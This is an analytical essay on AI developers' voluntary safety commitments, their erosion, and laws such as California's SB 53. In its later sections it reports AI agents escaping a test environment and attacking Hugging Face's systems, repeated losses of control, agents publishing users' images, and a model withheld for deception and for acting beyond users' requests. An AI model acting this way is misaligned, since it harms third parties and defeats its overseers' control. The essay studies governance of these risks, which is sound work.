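Regulators could also copy the Acid Rain Program's rule for broken monitors, which counted missing data against the company. If tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, the law could require the developer to treat it as dangerous. Anthropic has done this voluntarily with its safeguards against biological weapons. The burden is manageable when the safeguard is a filter on users' requests. A ban on release would be much harder to justify, because today's tests are so weak that a developer might have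 to hold back a harmless model for years.

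## How AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

AI developers have been making public safety promises for only about three years. Nobody has compared the companies that made them with similar companies that did not, though researchers have made that comparison for chemical plants. One group has scored how well each company kept an early set of pledges, and since 2025 several developers have had to choose between keeping a promise and releasing a product.

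### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws and publish reports on what their models could do. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, independent experts would carry out part of the testing. PBS noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

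*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched public evidence up to the end of 2024 for signs that each of the 16 companies had met them. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

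The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. This weakness is worrying because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters.

However, the study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security that never described it in public would score zero, and there are good reasons to withhold details that could help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so they had fewer weights to protect.

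The scoring could be generous too. Wang and colleagues credited a company for a constructive step even if its other conduct undermined that step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

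The 52% is the share of promises that outsiders could confirm more than 15 months after most of the companies had signed, not the share that the companies kept. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on only 76% of the 480 decisions, largely because the pledges were so vague. For example, it is hard to say what would count as failing to "advance privacy".

Companies did best where disclosure also benefited them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helped to promote them. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, showed that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

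The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than a year to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices already fitted the pledges better. Von Stein found the same selection problem among countries that signed a monetary agreement. The study can't separate the effect of signing from existing differences between early and late signatories, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they changed as a result.

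Inflection is an exception among the early signatories. It scored only 37%, perhaps because Microsoft had hired away two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

### The Seoul pledges and the late safety reports

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

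METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. All 12 were among the 20 signatories, so at most 60% of signatories met the deadline. The other eight, including Mistral of France and Samsung of South Korea, had published nothing that METR counted.

Even the figure of 12 slightly overstates compliance, because it includes xAI, which had published only a draft that would apply to future models. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed its May deadline and published the framework in August 2025.

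Several developers also released models before publishing safety information about them, or without publishing any. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available in March 2025 and published the model card, a short document describing a model and its tests, about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six weeks to publish a model card.

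None of these delays shows that a model was dangerous. But a safety report costs very little compared with training a model, and the companies had already run most of the tests. The most likely explanation, as with the sponsors who failed to post their trial results, is that nobody inside the company had the job of delaying a launch until the report was ready. This suggests that companies may be even less likely to keep more expensive promises.

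Google's and OpenAI's explanations also show how a developer can follow the wording of a promise without fulfilling its purpose, because the developer decides whether a release is "experimental" or a model is "frontier", and so whether the promise applies. Members of the public were using Gemini 2.5 Pro during those three weeks, even though Google called the release experimental.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

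The best early evidence that a voluntary framework changed a developer's conduct is that Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic says it also built increasingly accurate classifiers against chemical and biological weapons in order to comply with its policy.

A research prototype of the safety classifiers, which Anthropic described in January 2025, increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24%. The company later reduced the computing the classifiers required, which is the kind of progress it had hoped the policy would bring.

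We have only Anthropic's word that the policy was the reason it built the filters. The company might have built them anyway, since a terrorist attack planned with the help of its model would be ruinous. But a written requirement gives the people building a safeguard grounds to delay a launch until it is ready, and this plausibly made a difference.

Anthropic also eased its ASL-3 security standard eight days before activating ASL-3, so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, drew attention to the change. Most of the standard stayed in place, and it is very hard to protect weights against skilled employees who already have access. Still, the timing was suspicious, and an observer who checked only whether Anthropic complied with its policy in late May would have missed the change.

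### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's framework faced a harder test in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They were being evaluated on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks.

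OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, based on tests OpenAI ran afterwards. This is reassuring about those products, but it is a serious criticism of the testing, which apparently lacked the same safeguards. OpenAI's internal monitoring also had gaps, because it focused on the training runs and internal uses the company thought most dangerous and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

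Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times report, based on company emails, that staff had raised cybersecurity concerns months earlier. According to the report, executives asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

The incident also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets stricter safeguards for models at two levels of capability, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when the incident happened. A model below the top threshold had therefore already done the sort of thing the framework was meant to prevent, while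 it was still being tested.

### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from being rewarded for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer.

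On 7 August, OpenAI announced a second problem in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model it was testing, was Critical. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all uses of Astra as an agent.

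| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, then restored them case by case |
| July to August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work on it that did not meet the new requirements |
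| 18 August | Reported that the largest run and many Astra projects were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations |

Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first said it might be Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company planned to give paying ChatGPT customers access within days, but limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

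OpenAI has not said how much the pause cost. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers only to "great cost and delays to frontier research". The one figure it gives for the new safeguards is for monitoring, which needs computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Unlike the cost of the pause, this expense continues for as long as the monitoring does.

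OpenAI's conduct counts in favour of voluntary frameworks. The company tightened security when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, treating doubt as a reason for caution. It also acted alone. When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios. A company that keeps safety rules only while its rivals do would have had an excuse to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its cyber abilities.

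It is less clear that the written framework led to the most expensive steps. OpenAI says that its two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and that it decided it needed safeguards that "extend beyond" its existing framework. The American nuclear and chemical industries also tightened their rules after disasters. An embarrassing accident that harms another company can persuade managers to spend money on safety whether or not they already have a written policy.

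The framework had a more direct role in the delay to Astra. Its April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra in August. When it announced the possible Critical rating, it also announced stricter controls and let work that met them continue. This satisfied the rule only if those controls were adequate, and under the framework OpenAI decides whether they were.

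OpenAI itself also decided when Astra was safe to release, and it published some evidence. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, researchers gave models extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack in 56% of the tests with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but models can often tell when they are being tested, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra behaves in real use.

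A few weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

I think this is better evidence of restraint than the August pause, because OpenAI chose not to sell a model that was nearly ready. But it still had a leading model on the market, GPT-6 Astra, and a deceptive assistant could have annoyed customers as well as endangered them. OpenAI also made the decision during intense public attention to AI safety. We can't tell from this what OpenAI would do if it could keep up with a rival only by releasing an unsafe model.

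### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote more exceptions into their promises while they were strengthening some safeguards. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

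These conditions make the clause much better than permission to copy the least careful company. A public announcement would at least let outsiders object. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. The condition about overall risk is also easy to satisfy on paper, because once a rival has released its model, a company can nearly always argue that the danger already exists. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its three statements about Astra in August and September 2026, which is mildly encouraging.

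Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier. In its February 2025 framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Anthropic's clause shows how such an exception can grow. Williams and Freund trace it through three versions of the policy. In 2023, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a substantial effort to persuade the US government to act.

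The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, starts with a lower level of protection for future models than the previous version did. Anthropic will add the stronger measures if other developers adopt them or if it has a clear lead. The previous version started with the higher level and allowed Anthropic to lower it if competitors did less. In a race where no other developer is careful, both versions might lead to the same safeguards, but the previous one required Anthropic to explain why it was doing less.

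### Anthropic's 2026 policy

The February revision also removed Anthropic's commitment to pause. The company now makes a short list of promises it says it will keep whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. More demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights, have become recommendations to the industry.

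Anthropic also changed its public commitments for when AI begins to automate AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy drops this threshold and keeps only a later one, at which AI would double the pace of progress. Anthropic promises that at that point it will pursue the relevant goals in its safety plan, but it no longer promises to make the positive case.

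In return, Anthropic promised more information. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it decided to proceed. They also cover models used only internally that pose significantly greater risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for the coming months and years, but Anthropic says these are not "hard commitments". The company has also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, provided it can do so at a similar cost.

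Anthropic said it made the change because its thresholds were ambiguous, governments were acting slowly, and the strongest safeguards were difficult for it to put in place alone. It argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models, and the world might be no safer.

The company could have avoided the embarrassment by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would be sure to meet them. It says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because weak definitions would have let it keep the promise in name only, and far fewer people would have noticed. A chemical company could similarly satisfy Responsible Care's pollution code by saving office paper.

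Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options once it doubted it could meet its own standards. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that each new model added little danger. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they think was the best option. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

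They still worry that other developers will weaken their policies without adding the new reports. They also think a pause would have been a powerful signal, because a company that gives up revenue to make a point is more believable than one that publishes a worrying report and releases the model anyway. The loss of this option troubled them less than it did some critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

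I think that last point damages voluntary commitments more than Williams and Freund allow. If people who had studied the policy closely did not expect Anthropic to keep its most important promise, the promise cannot have reassured rivals much. Yet many less expert readers believed it. Mowshowitz and other critics complain that Anthropic enjoyed the trust that came with a firm commitment for more than two years, and pointed to the exceptions only when it wanted to drop the commitment. The reply that honesty is better than an unrealistic promise is a good defence of what Anthropic did in February 2026, but it hardly justifies letting people believe the promise until then.

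The timing also fits a pattern in which a company keeps a rule only until following it requires a sacrifice. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Revising the policy early can be responsible, since a company that waited until a dangerous model was ready would be under even greater pressure when it revised its rules. But because Anthropic changed the policy first, we will never find out whether it would have paused under the old one.

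Williams and Freund add that a company that believes in the collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation that would solve it. Amodei later asked for binding federal legislation, which partly answers their criticism, but he did so seven months after Anthropic dropped the promise.

### Weaker pledges to pause

Other companies were also weakening their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the July 2026 edition, it found that four leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause.

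The institute is not neutral about pausing, and its grades depend on the judgement of the experts it invites. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta each got a D. No company scored above a D on its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between a C and a C−. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can check it by comparing the old wording of a policy with the new.

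Several companies weakened the same kind of promise. The most demanding commitment they made in Seoul was not to develop or release a model with intolerable risks. A pledge to pause is the part of a framework most likely to delay or prevent a launch, and developers began to soften it as their models approached the levels where it could apply.

Anthropic and OpenAI became more willing to slow down in practice even as they loosened their written commitments. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 and later that year delayed a training run by at least six weeks. OpenAI gave itself more room to relax its safeguards in 2025 and paused some of its training in 2026. The people now in charge may well care about safety more than their companies' documents suggest. But restraint that depends on their judgement can end when they change their minds or are replaced, which is what a written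 promise was supposed to protect against.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The next round of promises, the White House accord, came the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Duball calls the accord's commitments the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Basu describes the accord as a deliberately light-touch, one-page document that refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

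The accord addresses some failures of the previous summer. It asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems, and to give the staff who oversee the models enough authority to act. If the New York Times account of ignored warnings at OpenAI is right, that authority could matter as much as any technical safeguard. The requirement that a board committee receive reports might also help, because executives who want to speed up testing would find it harder to keep staff concerns to themselves.

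But the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Asked about misuse of AI models, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with it. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and would be a more obvious agency to act against a company that misled the public about its safety work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Amodei both called the accord "a start".

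All of the six signatories except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges. Those five companies promised then that independent experts would do part of their testing, and three years later the government was again asking them to bring in outsiders. The new accord is more precise about who inside a company should receive the results. But it still gives the public no regular way to learn whether a company has done what it promised, which Wang and colleagues found to be the main weakness of the earlier pledges.

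The most relevant action so far is that Anthropic has given outside evaluators access, which OpenAI has said it intends to match. Those plans grew out of Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development, so they are weak evidence that the accord has changed anything. Evaluators who study models may also never check whether a company's internal controls work, which is the auditor's job under the accord. The six companies could show that they are keeping the accord by naming their auditors and publishing at least a summary of their findings. Without that, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has carried out every point or done nothing since September.

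## What happened when AI safety frameworks became legal duties

California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks since 1 January 2026. It was the first state statute written specifically for frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. OpenAI and Anthropic now have some promises that the law requires them to keep and others that they describe as going further, so we can begin to compare the two.

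### A law that lets companies write the rule

The legislators gave their reasons in the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. They accepted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that some reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public. So they required frameworks and left most of the content to the companies.

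SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, such as the thresholds it uses for dangerous capabilities and the risks of models it uses only internally. The law sets no minimum for any subject, so a developer could comply by choosing a very high threshold and explaining it clearly. Developers can also weaken their frameworks later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and no official has the power to reject the justification.

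But while a promise is in the framework, breaking it is illegal. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

SB 53 also narrows two excuses that developers used in 2025. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it makes the model available to others. The law exempts a release whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but that would be hard to argue about a product open to the public, as Google's "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro was. A company also can't decide for itself that a model isn't "frontier", as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. The law defines frontier models by computing power, although a model below the limit is still exempt.

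The law does much less to check compliance. It requires no outside audit and creates no inspectors. For models used internally, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state otherwise depends heavily on whistleblowers, but the law's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Other employees who notice a breach have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

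The duty to report accidents is also narrower than it sounds. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count as one only if somebody is hurt or killed. The law also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts if it does so outside a test meant to provoke this and the deception shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

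No injuries were reported when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, the best-known AI accident of the year, unless the models' behaviour fits the law's clause on deception.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows SB 53 closely, but it gives developers less time to report an incident and sets up a state office to oversee them. It does not take effect until January 2027.

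The EU's AI Act works differently, because its duties apply whatever a company has promised. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign, such as Meta, still have to meet the Act's requirements.

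| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; summarise risks from internal use | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks; under the Code, write a framework and send the regulator a report on each model |
| **Time to report a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
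| **Who checks** | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General can sue | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
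| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not it injures anyone. The Commission's power to evaluate models itself may matter more than its much larger fines, since Gujarat's polluters showed that severe penalties achieve little when companies control the measurements. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months.

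A weaker federal law could also displace California's SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes that a comprehensive federal bill is before Congress but has not passed.

### Why a binding promise may be a weaker one

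SB 53 gives a company's lawyers a reason to soften its promises. Suppose a draft framework says the company will not release a model above some threshold until outsiders have tested the safeguards. If the company publishes that promise and then breaks it, the state can sue. If it instead promises only to "consider outside testing where appropriate", it is hard to imagine what would count as a breach. Both versions satisfy the law, so choosing the first adds legal risk and gets the company nothing from the state in return.

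A company can also keep its ambitious promises in a separate document, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules. According to OpenAI's web page, this framework applies the relevant parts of the company's approach to "specific regulatory obligations". The older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of that approach and includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

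Anthropic had divided its promises in much the same way in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, and loss of control over AI, and has its own tiers of model capability. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks good practice should be, including where that differs from the law.

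There are innocent reasons for having two documents. Regulators want particular headings and definitions, and a company that experiments with stricter safeguards may reasonably not want a lawsuit each time an experiment fails. But with two documents, the state may be unable to directly enforce the promises a company is proudest of. It is also less clear which promises the law covers. In February, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by breaking the Preparedness Framework, but since May OpenAI has been able to argue that SB 53 now requires it to follow a different document.

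However, OpenAI's legal framework covers two risks, both specified by regulators, that its voluntary one does not treat as separate categories. The voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The legal *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offense and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are the four risks that every signatory to the EU's Code must assess, and the framework's tiers also come from the Code. SB 53 does not list risk categories that a framework must cover, but it requires developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

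The clearest weakening of 2026 was also in a voluntary policy. Anthropic dropped the Responsible Scaling Policy's promise to pause. It had separated that policy from its legal framework two months earlier, so fear of SB 53 penalties explains little of the decision. Those penalties are capped at $1 million, which would make them a weak explanation anyway, although lawyers may worry more about a public trial than about the fine.

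SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether in a document or an interview, so a developer could break the law by falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it would not stop a developer from openly dropping the policy.

### The Midas Project's allegations

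The February complaint concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said that the Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for such a model, against behaviour such as deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released it without them.

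OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project doubted the conclusion because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

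Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. Whoever is right, issuing a clarification with the model is a poor way to settle what a rule requires, because the company is interpreting its own rule when one reading would delay the launch and the other would not. A developer that wanted to be held to its framework would resolve the question before it had a model ready to release.

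The second set of allegations depends less on interpretation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of at least three violations in 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assess each new model in the four categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each, with safeguards that differ by tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the published reports on these models contain no tiers.

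OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and pointed to the evaluations it had published under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. Those evaluations are substantial, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in them even though that result was inconvenient for the company. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so it can't fill that gap, and the July incident had just shown why that category matters.

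OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, or reported them to the European AI Office under the Code. Either would answer the charge that it did not follow its framework, but perhaps not the whole complaint. AGORA's text of SB 53 also requires the public report on each model to summarise the framework's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. OpenAI has the better argument on harmful manipulation, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control but not manipulation.

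If a court agreed with the Midas Project, it would also have to decide how to count the violations. It could count one for each of the three releases, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, or one for each missing tier, which would make twelve. No court or regulator has ruled on either set of allegations, and the Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating the first.

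The undisputed part is still informative. OpenAI wrote the commitment in May and could have worded it however it liked. Filling in four tiers takes little work compared with the evaluations it did publish. Most sponsors of overdue clinical trials had a duty that took equally little work, and many responded within weeks of a reminder. But OpenAI had its reminder in February, when the first allegations were public.

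### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, alongside wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

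The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

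SB 53 forbids a developer to break its own framework. But the title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites two older state laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and neither Barmann nor Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, mentions a claim under SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes as well as unfair or fraudulent ones.

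The older laws probably suit the state better than SB 53, which offers only a capped fine. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. To use SB 53, he would also have to show which sentence of its framework OpenAI broke, and the February dispute suggests that argument could take a long time. To establish a public nuisance, the state would instead have to show, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safety, whether or not OpenAI broke a promise.

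Nuisance law is still an uncertain route. California used it against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar theory about opioids in 2021. OpenAI can argue that even a serious attack on one company does not harm the public at large. The state answers that the same failures could expose power grids or hospitals.

California Attorney General Bonta also states in his complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, and a "loss of control" could mean anything from a serious intrusion to an agent briefly reaching a website it shouldn't have. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the full set of incidents and of answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

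OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers' accidents may help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's usual standard, but they do not show that it took enough care. No court has decided whether these allegations, or those in the Midas Project's complaints, are true.

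### When a broken promise is a misleading statement

The Unfair Competition Law matters beyond this case because it can apply to promises that no law required a company to make. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI's safety policies help show what the company led people to believe, but the state isn't asking the court to enforce them as contracts.

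The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use a similar argument under Section 5 of the FTC Act. According to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect the consumer's decision. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a developer told business customers that its agents ran in isolated environments but had never checked, it could be liable even if it sincerely believed the claim.

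Applying this to a safety framework is harder. Few people read a framework before choosing a chatbot. Frameworks also consist largely of plans, and a plan was not necessarily misleading when it was published just because the company later changed it. Anthropic's old policy always allowed for revision, which would help the company in court even though many readers took the pause commitment as firm. Claims about the present, such as "we monitor all our tests", are riskier for a company than promises about what it will do with a future model.

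The FTC can also call a practice unfair, whatever the company said about it. It would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A general fear of advanced AI would not meet that test, but some of this year's incidents come closer. Brinsa reports that OpenAI's agents posted on outside websites 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Those users had not opted out of having their data used to train models, but that doesn't mean they agreed to have their images published.

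The FTC confirmed on 30 September, the day after the White House accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Officials said the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July. The agency planned to ask METR, which had reviewed the incident, for information. It had not said whether it was pursuing deception, unfairness or both. It has announced no findings.

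Privacy policies suggest where this could lead. Most American websites once had no general federal duty to publish one, but the FTC treated breaking a published policy as deception. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5, so a first case mostly puts the company under closer supervision, much like the strict list in Harrington's model. Breaking the resulting order can lead to a very large penalty. Facebook settled a deception case in 2012 and accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC concluded that it had broken that order.

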